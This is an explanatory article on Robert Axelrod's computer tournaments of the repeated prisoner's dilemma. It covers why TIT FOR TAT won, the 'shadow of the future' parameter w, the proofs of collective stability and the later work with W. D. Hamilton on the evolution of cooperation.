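# Axelrod's Computer Tournaments and the Origin of the "Shadow of the Future"

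## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's reason for a tournament

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, organised two tournaments between computer programs and published the results in 1980. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the same two players meet many times and each time choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other. TIT FOR TAT, a four-line program from the peace researcher Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. In a 1981 paper with the biologist W. D. Hamilton and a 1984 book, Axelrod argued that cooperation like TIT FOR TAT's can last among selfish players if they are likely enough to meet again. Social scientists now call the influence of expected future meetings on present choices the "shadow of the future".

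In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) asks when egoists will cooperate without a central authority over them. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that they will not, and that people therefore need a strong government. But nations have no government above them, and much of ordinary life goes on where no court would intervene. Senators trade favours, for example, and a journalist writes kindly about a source in the hope of another leak. Egoists in Axelrod's sense can still care about others. A sister's concern for her brother can count as part of her own interest, and Axelrod assumes only that such concern does not settle every conflict between them.

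### The single game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives a player's points for each combination in Axelrod's version, and it is the same for both players.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward for mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation to defect) | P = 1 (punishment for mutual defection) |

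If a player expects the other to cooperate, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the player expects the other to defect, cooperating earns nothing and defecting earns 1. Defecting scores higher either way, so the player does not need to guess what the other will do. But the other player can reason in the same way, and the two then get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Axelrod's example is a pair of industrial countries with trade barriers against each other. Both would gain if both removed them, yet each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

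In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs must run in the order T, R, P, S from best to worst, and R must be larger than the average of T and S. The second condition matters only when the players meet repeatedly, because they could then take turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 points a move, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, the average would be 3.5, and both players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. The second condition rules this out, so "cooperating" has one clear meaning.

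The payoffs don't have to meet any other conditions. They can be larger for one player than for the other, or impossible to compare, such as an inside story for the journalist and a favourable hearing for the official. The particular numbers do matter in a tournament, because the programs' totals depend on them. Cooperation also doesn't have to be good for anyone else. Two firms that keep their prices high together are cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense.

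Axelrod also excluded the usual ways of escaping the dilemma. The players cannot make binding promises or threats, leave the game, change each other's payoffs, or know how the other has treated third parties. In the basic model, neither ever misreads a move. Each player can base a choice only on the pair's earlier moves, and in a single game there are none.

### Why a known last move spoils cooperation

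The prisoner's dilemma was played repeatedly from the beginning. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game around 1950 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of prisoners and their sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to understand. The name first appeared in print in 1957, in *Games and Decisions*, a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa from which Axelrod later learned game theory as an undergraduate.

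Repetition lets a player punish a defection on a later move, but Luce and Raiffa showed that this does not produce cooperation between fully rational players who know how long the game will last. In a game of 200 moves, both players defect on move 200 because there is no later move on which they could be punished. Each player can foresee this on move 199. Since defection on move 200 is already certain, cooperating on move 199 cannot prevent it and defecting cannot make it worse, so both defect on move 199 as well. The same reasoning applies to move 198, and so on back to the first move, so the players never cooperate. The argument holds for a game of any known length.

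The argument is valid, but it requires each player to carry the reasoning through every move and to expect the other to do the same. In the memoir *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) accepts the logic but doubts that it describes people. Axelrod would not have expected a real opponent who understood the game to reason backward through 200 moves, and would at least have tried some cooperation at the start to see whether anything came of it. Luce and Raiffa themselves conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if the game were repeated. The early evidence was mixed. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) discussed experiments that had found little cooperation and seemed to leave the conjecture without support. Lave also reported higher levels of cooperation from other experiments, and attributed the disagreement mainly to differences in technique.

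A cleaner theoretical way around the backward argument is to remove the known last move. If the players cannot tell which meeting will be their last, the argument has no starting point. This works only if the game has no known maximum length. Two players who know that the game cannot run past move 200 can start reasoning from move 200, even if it will probably stop sooner. Axelrod points out that in most real dealings, people do not know when they will meet for the last time.

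Leaving the end of the game open removes an argument against cooperation, but two players who expect only defection from each other still have no reason to cooperate, however long they keep meeting. Whether cooperation can benefit the players depends on how much the later moves count.

### w, the weight of the next move

Axelrod gives two reasons why the future counts for less than the present. People tend to value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it, and the players may not meet again, because one of them may move away, change jobs, die or go bankrupt. Axelrod combines both reasons in a single number between 0 and 1, w, which is the weight of the next move relative to the present one. If there is a 95 percent chance of another meeting, and a player values a point at the next meeting at 95 percent of a point now, then w is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

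The chance of meeting again and the players' patience are interchangeable in the algebra, but in practice a long lease or a permanent posting can make two people more likely to meet again without making either of them more patient.

With w in hand one can put a value on a game that has no fixed end. A player who gets 1 point on every move receives 1 now, w for the next move, w² for the one after that, and so on:

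1 + w + w² + w³ + ... = 1/(1 − w)

Let V be the total value of an endless stream of single points, where each move counts w times as much as the one before. After the first move, the same stream remains but starts one move later, so it is worth wV. Hence V = 1 + wV, which gives V = 1/(1 − w). The stream is worth 2 points if w is 0.5 and 10 if w is 0.9. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a move and mutual defection earns 1, so at w = 0.9 endless mutual cooperation is worth 30 points, compared with 10 for endless mutual defection.

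A player who permanently ruins the relationship gets the payoffs for mutual defection instead of those for mutual cooperation, starting with the next move. Valued at the present move, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, while the immediate gain from defecting against a cooperator is only 2. The loss shrinks as w falls, and below a certain value of w, which Axelrod later worked out, it no longer deters defection. The name "shadow of the future" comes from Axelrod's description of how the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present". In a short retrospective in *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) stated the whole result as a condition that the shadow of the future be "long enough".

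The book's first illustration is the United States Congress. In its first four decades, roughly two in five members were replaced at each election, held every two years. By the 1970s, according to the figures Axelrod cites, the proportion was one in five or fewer, so any two members had become more likely to keep dealing with each other. Early observers of Washington complained of deceit and treachery, whereas later ones described a Senate that depended on members returning favours. This fits the theory, but so much else about American politics changed over the same period that it is hardly a test.

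### Why no strategy is best against everyone

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that specifies a move for every situation that could arise, given everything that has happened so far. Two very simple strategies matter most for what follows.

- ALL D defects on every move.
- TIT FOR TAT cooperates on the first move and from then on copies the other player's previous move.

When ALL D meets TIT FOR TAT, ALL D gets 5 points on the first move and TIT FOR TAT gets 0. After that, both defect on every move and get 1 point each time. When two TIT FOR TATs meet, they cooperate throughout.

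Axelrod's first formal proposition is that, if w is large enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. The proof needs only two opponents. Against ALL D, the best reply is always to defect, because cooperation will never be returned. The other opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. At w = 0.9, a player who never defects against this opponent collects 30 points. A player who defects from the start collects 5 points on the first move and then 1 point on each later move, worth 9 in all, for a total of 14. The best first move therefore depends on the opponent's strategy, which a player cannot know at the start.

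A chess player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move available, because whatever is good for one side is bad for the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same assumption hurts the player who makes it. A player who always expects the worst will always defect, and anyone who retaliates will defect in return, including opponents who would have been glad to cooperate.

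### From the threat of war to a contest of programs

Axelrod became interested in the repeated prisoner's dilemma through a fear of nuclear war. The Cuban Missile Crisis happened during Axelrod's second year at college and, according to the memoir, left Axelrod with a lasting puzzlement at how close two governments had come to disaster and a wish to do something about the risk. The game seemed to capture the problem in a simple form. In an arms race, each side races ahead for fear of falling behind, though both would be better off slowing down. Axelrod later described the goal as learning how to promote cooperation, but the more immediate question was how a sensible player should act. In *How Political Science Can Enrich Other Disciplines*, Axelrod (2014) recalls finding various answers in the literature but no definitive one.

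Existing research offered little guidance on how to play the game well. Psychologists had published hundreds of articles on it in fifteen years, so many that Axelrod calls it the "E. coli of social psychology". But nearly all their subjects were seeing the formal game for the first time, and watching beginners is a poor way to study good play, as it would be in chess. Published experiments also showed people changing their play by trial and error, sometimes out of boredom, so it would have been hard to tell which choices had earned the points. Studies of politicians and business leaders had experienced subjects, but decisions at that level come slowly and under changing circumstances, and researchers had analysed no more than a few dozen. Theorists tended to change the game in ways that removed the dilemma, for instance by taxing defection.

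Axelrod then tried something in between, a person playing against a program whose strategy was known to Axelrod and hidden from the player. In Axelrod's memoir the player is James March, an eminent social scientist who already knew the game. After a few moves March was delighted to be ahead of the computer, and did not notice that both of them were scoring badly. (A recollection that Axelrod published in 2012 has the sociologist James Coleman in this role, so at least the name is uncertain.)

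A game against TIT FOR TAT shows how easy it is to make this mistake. A player who defects on all 200 moves finishes with 204 points to the program's 199, which would count as a win in chess or football. Two players who cooperated throughout would have 600 each. Points in the prisoner's dilemma are not taken from the other player, so finishing ahead is no sign of playing well. If someone that experienced could make the mistake of counting the lead, then having experts play the game would not reliably show how to get a high score.

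Axelrod concluded that both sides had to play strategies designed in advance to cover every contingency. A program does this by taking the history of the game so far as input on each move and returning either "cooperate" or "defect". Its author has to decide beforehand how to respond to a first defection, or a long run of them, and cannot change the strategy out of boredom halfway through. Afterwards, anyone can read the rule and trace its score to the moves that produced it.

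Axelrod still had to choose the opponents. No strategy is best against everyone, so a program's score means little unless we know which programs it played. He began by programming strategies that experts had already proposed in print, which drew on ideas as different as deterrence, reciprocity and statistical learning, and setting them against each other. He then invited experts to write new ones. Most of the entrants had published on game theory, and all of them knew that their programs would play those of other informed people who were also trying to score well. The entrants thus supplied one another's opponents, which spared Axelrod from choosing the field alone and made it likely that the field included the best ideas of the time. The result still depended on who entered, since different experts could have sent in different programs, and a different program might have won.

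Axelrod took the tournament format from computer chess. In high school he had read an article by Arthur Samuel about a program that taught itself to play better checkers. He later followed the chess programs of the 1960s and the tournaments between them that began in 1970. Because good chess programs were complicated, he assumed that the winner of a prisoner's dilemma tournament would probably be complicated too.

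## The two tournaments and why TIT FOR TAT won

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs to the first tournament. Axelrod added a fifteenth, RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal probability on every move. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself, in games of exactly 200 moves. Some programs made random choices, so Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times and averaged the scores. Two players who cooperate throughout a game get 600 points each, and two who always defect get 200 each.

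The scores Axelrod printed show that at least some entrants knew the length of the games, although some later accounts say he kept it secret. When TIT FOR TAT met a program by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, it got 595 points and their program got 600. Those are the scores if both cooperate for 198 moves (594 points each), Tideman and Chieruzzi's program defects on move 199, and both defect on move 200. Tideman and Chieruzzi could only have timed that defection if they knew when the game would end. The backward argument from a known last move therefore affected the tournament, but only in the last moves of some games.

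TIT FOR TAT won with an average of 504.5 points a game, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program came second with 500.4. The winner was also the shortest program submitted, at four lines. The longest had 77 lines and came second to last.

Anatol Rapoport, who submitted TIT FOR TAT, trained as a concert pianist in Vienna before taking a doctorate in mathematics at Chicago in 1941. According to Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, Rapoport ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma with Albert Chammah at the University of Michigan in the early 1960s. He also campaigned against the Vietnam War and helped organise the first teach-in, a night of lectures and seminars, in 1965. He moved to the University of Toronto in 1970.

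TIT FOR TAT was already well known. It had come second in a preliminary tournament, and Axelrod had sent most of the entrants a description of that contest. Many of them tried to improve on TIT FOR TAT, but all their versions scored lower than the original.

### What separated the high scores from the low ones

A program's success depended most on whether it was "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect. (For the first tournament, he also counted programs that waited until the last couple of moves.) The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points. None of the other seven was nice, and the best of them averaged 401. Neither the length of a program nor its author's discipline explained how well it did.

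Nice programs did well largely because there were so many of them. Each played eight of its fifteen games against nice programs, including one against a copy of itself, and got about 600 points in each of those eight. A single nice program among fourteen that always defected would have had only one such game, against its own copy.

The nice programs scored almost the same against one another, so their ranking depended on their games against the other programs. Axelrod found that two of these largely determined the ranking, and called them "kingmakers". The more important was DOWNING, by Leslie Downing. Axelrod does not name the second in the book, but the scores suggest it was James Graaskamp's program. The table shows how the eight nice programs scored against these two and against RANDOM.

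| Nice program | Overall average | With DOWNING | With Graaskamp | With RANDOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT | 504.5 | 597 | 597 | 441 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.4 | 601 | 310 | 573 |
| Nydegger | 485.5 | 158 | 433 | 464 |
| Grofman | 481.9 | 309 | 376 | 507 |
| Shubik | 480.7 | 271 | 348 | 543 |
| Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 477.8 | 200 | 319 | 592 |
| Friedman | 473.4 | 207 | 307 | 598 |
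| Davis | 471.8 | 194 | 307 | 598 |

DOWNING keeps running estimates of how often the other player cooperates after DOWNING cooperates and after it defects. If the two are about equal, the other player does not seem to be responding, and DOWNING defects. If the other player cooperates more often after DOWNING cooperates, DOWNING cooperates. But it starts both estimates at one half, which amounts to assuming that the other player is unresponsive, so it defects on the first two moves. TIT FOR TAT and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program reacted in a way that made DOWNING's estimates favor cooperation. The other six nice programs reacted differently and never recovered from the bad start.

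TIT FOR TAT scored the worst of the eight nice programs against RANDOM, because it kept answering RANDOM's chance cooperation with cooperation. James Friedman's program did much better because it never cooperates again after its opponent's first defection, which is the best response to an opponent whose moves don't depend on its own. The same rule lost it almost 400 points against DOWNING, which would have cooperated if given the chance. Axelrod describes Friedman's program as the least forgiving and lowest-scoring of the nice programs, although his own results put Morton Davis's slightly below it.

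TIT FOR TAT finished about 60 points ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi over all fifteen games. Their scores against Graaskamp's program alone differed by 287 points. A few changes to the list of entrants could easily have produced another winner.

### The game with JOSS

Programs that were not nice often did badly because one defection led to many more. Axelrod's main example is JOSS, by the Swiss mathematician Johann Joss. JOSS plays like TIT FOR TAT but defects one time in ten after the other player cooperates.

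In the game that Axelrod prints, JOSS and TIT FOR TAT cooperated for five moves. JOSS then made one of its random defections on move 6. TIT FOR TAT copied the defection on move 7, while JOSS copied TIT FOR TAT's earlier cooperation. On move 8 JOSS defected and TIT FOR TAT cooperated, and they kept alternating until move 24. On move 25 it was TIT FOR TAT's turn to defect and JOSS's turn to cooperate, but JOSS made another random defection. Because both had defected on the same move, each copied the other's defection, and neither cooperated again in the remaining 175 moves.

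| Moves | What happened | TIT FOR TAT | JOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperated | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | JOSS alone defected 10 times, TIT FOR TAT alone 9 times | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defected | 176 | 176 |
| **Total** | | **236** | **241** |

JOSS scored 5 points more than its opponent but about 360 fewer than it would have earned from steady cooperation. Over the whole tournament it averaged 304 points and came twelfth. Axelrod concluded that the entrants had not thought far enough ahead. They knew that a defection earns more at once, and many saw that the other player might punish it. They overlooked that a program that answers this punishment with another defection loses points many times over because of its own first defection.

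TIT FOR TAT partly caused the echo, because it answered every defection with one of its own. Two copies of TIT FOR TAT would start the same alternation if one of them defected by accident, which matters in later work on games with noise.

### How a program can win without beating anyone

TIT FOR TAT scored 5 points less than JOSS in this game, and it could not have outscored JOSS in any game. If both players make the same choice on a move, they get the same points. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 points more. TIT FOR TAT defects only in answer to a defection on the previous move, so it can never have defected more often than its opponent. It can fall behind by at most 5 points, which happens when the opponent defects on the last move and TIT FOR TAT has no move left to answer.

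The tournament ranked programs by their own average scores, so these small deficits hardly mattered. TIT FOR TAT scored at least 595 points in nine of its fourteen games with other programs, and 600 with a copy of itself. JOSS beat TIT FOR TAT in the game above but scored only 241 points, less than half of what steady cooperation would have earned.

### The programs that would have beaten it

Axelrod warned against concluding from the first tournament that TIT FOR TAT is always the best strategy. He tried other programs against the same entrants and found three that would have won.

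- TIT FOR TWO TATS defects only after two defections in a row, and would have averaged 532 points. It ignores a single defection, so no echo starts. Axelrod had sent this very program to the entrants as a sample of how to write an entry, and any of them could have won by sending it back.
- LOOK AHEAD, which borrowed techniques from chess programs, would have averaged 520. It had won the preliminary tournament.
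- A revised DOWNING would have averaged 542. The only change was to begin by assuming that the other player was responsive. The original came tenth.

Axelrod concluded from these results that the experts had been too competitive, too unforgiving and too pessimistic about their opponents. On this evidence, a program more forgiving than TIT FOR TAT should have done even better. He published his analysis and invited everyone to try again.

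### The second tournament

Axelrod announced the second tournament in magazines for users of small computers and received 62 entries from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. All had received the analysis of the first tournament and knew the others had too. Anyone could submit any program, including someone else's, but only Rapoport sent in TIT FOR TAT.

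This time the players could not know which move would be the last. After each move the game had a 0.00346 chance of ending, so w, the chance of another move, was 0.99654. Axelrod chose w so that the median game would last 200 moves. He drew five lengths at random (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. The average was 151 moves, so steady mutual cooperation earned each player an average of 453 points per game.

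TIT FOR TAT won again, with 434.73 points. The runner-up, by Danny Champion, had 433.88. All but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. Niceness was still a good predictor of success, though no longer a perfect one, and its correlation with the final score was 0.58.

The forgiving programs that looked promising after the first tournament did much worse in the second. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered TIT FOR TWO TATS, which came 24th. Two people entered the revised DOWNING, and both finished in the bottom half. Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that nice and forgiving programs do well, while others had reasoned that if many programs were going to be forgiving, a program could gain by exploiting them.

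David Gladstein's TESTER is an example. It defects on the first move to see how the other player responds. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates once as a kind of apology and then plays TIT FOR TAT. Otherwise it cooperates on moves 2 and 3 and then defects on every other move. TESTER never defects twice in a row against TIT FOR TWO TATS, so TIT FOR TWO TATS never retaliates. It gets 3 points on one move and 0 on the next, and ended with only about 227 points. TIT FOR TAT retaliated on the second move, after which both cooperated. It got 452 points, one less than if both had cooperated throughout.

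Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER waited longer to defect, usually cooperating for a dozen moves or more first. If the other player kept cooperating, it defected more often. But as long as it averaged at least 2.25 points a move, it never defected twice in a row or on more than a quarter of the moves.

TRANQUILIZER and TESTER hurt their victims more than they helped themselves. They came 27th and 46th because too many of their opponents retaliated. TIT FOR TAT did well partly because the two groups of entrants had lowered each other's scores. Still, the entries averaged 2.60 points a move, up from 2.10 in the first tournament. Steady mutual cooperation earns 3 points a move, and steady mutual defection earns 1.

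### Would it have won against a different field?

Axelrod tested this by changing the mix of opponents. He found that an entry's scores with just five of the programs accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the final scores. For each of the five, he calculated what would have happened if the kind of opponent it represented had carried five times as much weight. A sixth calculation gave extra weight to the part of the scores that the five did not explain. TIT FOR TAT won five of these six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, behind a program by Robert Leyland that had come 49th in the real tournament.

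This is good evidence that the victory did not depend on any one group of entrants. But all six calculations use the same 63 programs in different proportions, so they cannot show how TIT FOR TAT would do against strategies that nobody entered.

Axelrod then let the proportions change by themselves, in what he called an "ecological" simulation. All the programs start with equal shares of a population. In each generation, a program's average score is calculated from its results in the tournament, with common opponents counting for more than rare ones. Its share then grows or shrinks according to that score:

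new share = old share × (program's average score ÷ average score of the whole population)

Suppose half the population plays TIT FOR TAT and half plays ALL D, in games of 200 moves. TIT FOR TAT gets 600 points with its own kind and 199 with ALL D, an average of 399.5. ALL D gets 204 with TIT FOR TAT and 200 with its own kind, an average of 202. In the next generation, TIT FOR TAT has 66 percent of the population. It now meets its own kind more often, so its average rises to about 465 points, while ALL D's stays close to 200. In the generation after that, TIT FOR TAT has about 82 percent.

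With the real entries, TIT FOR TAT led throughout. The eleven lowest-ranked programs had lost half their share by the fifth generation, and the bottom third had almost disappeared by the fiftieth. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations. It had earned much of its score by exploiting weaker programs, so it began to shrink as they died out, and it was gone by generation 1,000.

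Axelrod's published accounts differ on how far TIT FOR TAT spread in the simulation. The book chapter based on his 1981 paper with Hamilton says that it "gradually displaces all other strategies". The chapter that reports the simulation says only that, after 1,000 generations, TIT FOR TAT was the most common program and still growing faster than any other. The graph in that chapter supports the more modest claim, since its scale stops at about 14 percent of the population.

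TIT FOR TAT could not have taken over, because nice programs always cooperate with one another. Once only nice programs are left, they all get the same score and their shares stop changing. The simulation also never introduces a new strategy, so it shows which entries could live together but not whether a newcomer could invade them.

### Axelrod's advice to players

Axelrod attributed TIT FOR TAT's success to four properties: it is nice, provocable (it answers a defection at once), forgiving, and clear enough for the other player to understand. Based on these results, he advised players not to be envious, not to be the first to defect, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

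The evidence for being nice is the strongest, since nice programs did better in both tournaments. The evidence for prompt retaliation comes mainly from the second, where TESTER and TRANQUILIZER exploited programs that were slow to respond. The right amount of forgiveness is less clear, since TIT FOR TWO TATS would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Axelrod says it depends on whether endless retaliation or exploitation is the greater danger. When a player doesn't know which to expect, he recommends about one defection for each defection as a reasonable choice.

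Clarity is the least certain of the four. Short programs did no better on average than long ones in either tournament. Axelrod argues that a player who seems to choose at random gives others no reason to cooperate. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that the last-placed program in the second tournament, which finished below RANDOM, responded to its opponents so obscurely that it seemed not to respond at all. Entrants also knew that they would probably meet TIT FOR TAT and could design their programs to get along with it, an advantage that had little to do with how clearly it played.

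The warning against envy came partly from the classroom. Axelrod had students play the game for several dozen moves and told them to collect as many points as they could, as if each were worth a dollar, without caring how the other player did. They compared scores anyway, and sooner or later one would defect to get ahead, the other would retaliate, and both would do worse. The advice assumes that players want a high score for themselves. If they only want to finish ahead of the other player, ALL D is the best strategy, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

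According to Hofstadter, Rapoport cautioned against making too much of TIT FOR TAT, which he thought sometimes retaliated too harshly. It can also be too lenient. In a later tournament at Indiana University, several close variants of TIT FOR TAT beat it by defecting steadily once they classified an opponent as unresponsive. Entrants in Axelrod's second tournament had tried the same idea without success, because their programs sometimes gave up on opponents that would have cooperated with a more patient player.

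Axelrod also limits the advice to relationships that are likely to last. He says a player who will probably never meet the other again does better to defect at once than to be nice. Neither tournament could test this, because the first had games of 200 moves and the second had a w of more than 0.99.

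## The proof that reciprocity needs a large enough w

The second tournament used a w of 0.99654, which implies an expected game length of about 289 moves, so its results could not show how far w can fall before TIT FOR TAT stops working. Axelrod (1981) used algebra instead of simulation to find this out in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*.

Axelrod took the set-up from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Everyone in a large population plays TIT FOR TAT except one newcomer, who uses a different strategy. The newcomer meets only TIT FOR TAT players, while those players almost always meet one another. The new strategy "invades" if it scores more against TIT FOR TAT than TIT FOR TAT scores against itself. Axelrod calls a strategy "collectively stable" if no other strategy can invade it.

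### Checking every possible challenger

A newcomer could try infinitely many strategies, but the proof needs to consider only a few because TIT FOR TAT's next move depends only on the newcomer's last one. At any point in the game, TIT FOR TAT is about to either cooperate or defect, and nothing else about the earlier moves affects the rest of the game. A reply that is best in either situation is therefore best every time that situation comes up.

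TIT FOR TAT begins by cooperating. If the newcomer's best reply is to cooperate, the same situation recurs on the next move, so the two cooperate forever. If the best reply is to defect, TIT FOR TAT defects on the next move, and the newcomer has to choose again. If the newcomer then keeps defecting, it is playing ALL D. If it cooperates instead, TIT FOR TAT returns to cooperation and the newcomer defects again, so it alternates between defection and cooperation for the rest of the game. If neither ALL D nor alternation scores more than steady cooperation, no strategy does.

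Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − w). ALL D gets T once and P on every later move, so it fails to invade if

T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

An alternating player gets T and S in turn. Each pair of moves is worth T + wS and counts w² times as much as the pair before, so alternation fails to invade if

(T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

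With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, TIT FOR TAT can keep out ALL D if w is at least 1/2, and alternation if w is at least 2/3. It has to resist both, so its threshold is 2/3. If w is only the chance of another meeting, a w of 2/3 means three meetings on average. The table gives the scores of three ways of playing against TIT FOR TAT.

| w | TIT FOR TAT | Alternating | ALL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |
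| 2/3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

At w = 0.6 alternation invades although ALL D still does worse than TIT FOR TAT, so anyone who checked only ALL D would set the threshold too low. (For alternation at w = 0.3, Axelrod prints 6.2 in the book. The formula gives 5.5, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

The threshold of 2/3 is specific to TIT FOR TAT and these payoffs. A strategy that defects forever after the other player's first defection can resist invasion when w is at least 1/2, because alternating between defection and cooperation gains nothing against an opponent who never cooperates again. But no strategy that opens with cooperation can resist ALL D when w is below 1/2. ALL D would get 5 points from it on the first move and at least 1 on each later move, which at such values of w adds up to more than the strategy's users can get from one another,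 since they average at most 3 points a move.

Before Axelrod, others had looked for conditions under which cooperation could last. Axelrod's book refers readers to Luce and Raiffa and to the economists Mordecai Kurz and Jack Hirshleifer for related results. Michael Taylor had analysed the repeated game with a limited set of strategies in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976). Axelrod presents his advance as allowing any strategy to be the challenger.

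### How cooperation gets started

A high w makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it, because ALL D is collectively stable at every value of w. At w = 0.9, a lone TIT FOR TAT player among defectors gets 9 points from each opponent, while the defectors get 10 from one another.

Many other outcomes are possible too. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) cites the folk theorem, a general result about equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If w is high enough, any attainable pair of payoffs can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what mutual defection would give.

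Axelrod's way out of universal defection is for cooperators to arrive in a cluster and have some of their meetings with one another. Let p be the share of a TIT FOR TAT player's meetings that are with other TIT FOR TAT players. At w = 0.9, those meetings are worth 30 points each and the rest are worth 9, so TIT FOR TAT does better than the defectors' 10 if

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

About 5 percent of meetings is therefore enough. For other values of w the requirement is p > (1 − w)/(3 − w), or one meeting in seven at w = 2/3 and one in five at w = 1/2. With the w of the second tournament, the formula gives about one in 580, although Axelrod writes that one in a thousand would be enough. A cluster of TIT FOR TAT players can also displace ALL D when w is too low for them to resist later invasion. At w = 1/2, for example, they can displace ALL D, but a newcomer who alternates between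 defecting and cooperating can then invade them.

The calculation assumes that the newcomers meet one another far more often than they would by chance. If everyone meets at random and w = 0.9, TIT FOR TAT must make up more than one-seventeenth of the population to outscore ALL D. A cluster can grow past that size, and its members then no longer need to meet one another more often than chance. Axelrod suggests that the first clusters in the early United States Congress may have been the small groups of members who lodged together in boarding houses.

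Clustering does not help defectors invade a population that plays a nice strategy. Players of a nice strategy average 3 points a move with one another, the most any strategy can average against its own kind, so invaders gain no advantage over them by meeting one another. If a single invader cannot outscore the natives, a group cannot either. Axelrod concludes that social evolution has a "ratchet", which lets cooperation in and then keeps it from slipping back.

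### Hamilton and cooperation without foresight

The proof doesn't require the players to think. If points stand for surviving offspring and parents pass on their strategies, natural selection favours the strategies that score higher. Axelrod suspected that biologists would find the results useful and invited W. D. Hamilton to develop them with him. Their paper, "The Evolution of Cooperation", appeared in *Science* in 1981, and Axelrod later gave his book the same title. The paper applied the game even to bacteria, which can respond to chemical changes in their surroundings and so, in a limited way, to what their neighbours do.

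The biologist Robert Trivers had already argued in 1971 that natural selection could favour helping unrelated animals that later return the help, which he called "reciprocal altruism". Axelrod and Hamilton added the probability that two individuals will meet again, and explained how reciprocity could begin in a population where no animals cooperate.

Hamilton's own field, the theory of kinship, supplied part of that account. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry copies of it. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so suppose that each adds half of the other's points to its own. Cooperating with a sibling who defects is then worth 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, while defecting is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so ALL D is no longer stable, even in a single meeting. Defecting against a sibling who cooperates is still tempting, since it is worth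 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5.

Animals often cannot tell exactly who their relatives are, and one sign of kinship is that the other animal cooperates in return. Selection can therefore favour withdrawing help from those who don't reciprocate. Once animals help conditionally, Axelrod and Hamilton argue, cooperation can spread to less and less closely related partners, provided they meet often enough. Their example is a sea bass with both male and female organs. Two fish pair up and roughly take turns laying eggs, which takes more resources than fertilising them. They lay only a few eggs at a time, in up to ten spawnings a day, and pairs tend to break up if one fish does less than its share.

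The model also predicts that both partners become more likely to defect when one is ill or old, because further meetings are then less likely and w is lower. Axelrod and Hamilton extend this to microbes that live harmlessly in a healthy host but might harm one that is likely to die soon, which could explain why many diseases have both a chronic and an acute phase. They call the suggestion speculative, and a sick host's weaker defences could produce the same pattern without any change in the microbe's strategy.

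### The dispute over evolutionary stability

In the book's version of the *Science* paper, TIT FOR TAT is "evolutionarily stable" if and only if w is large enough, but the proof establishes only collective stability, a weaker condition. Collective stability requires that no newcomer score more against the common strategy than that strategy scores against itself. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give the standard definition of evolutionary stability, which also covers ties. If a newcomer scores the same against the common strategy as that strategy scores against itself, the common strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind.

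ALL C, a strategy that cooperates on every move, shows why ties matter. Nobody defects in a population of TIT FOR TAT players, so an ALL C newcomer behaves exactly as they do. At w = 0.9, both strategies earn 30 points against themselves and each other, so selection favours neither, and the share of ALL C can drift upwards by chance. But ALL D earns 50 points from each ALL C player it meets and 14 from each TIT FOR TAT player. Once ALL C passes 44 percent of the population, ALL D averages more than 30 and can invade. A higher w barely helps, because this threshold never rises above 50 percent.

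According to a footnote in the book, the two kinds of stability are equivalent for nice strategies. TIT FOR TAT is a counterexample. It is nice, and it is collectively stable if w is large enough, but it only ties with ALL C and so fails the stricter test.

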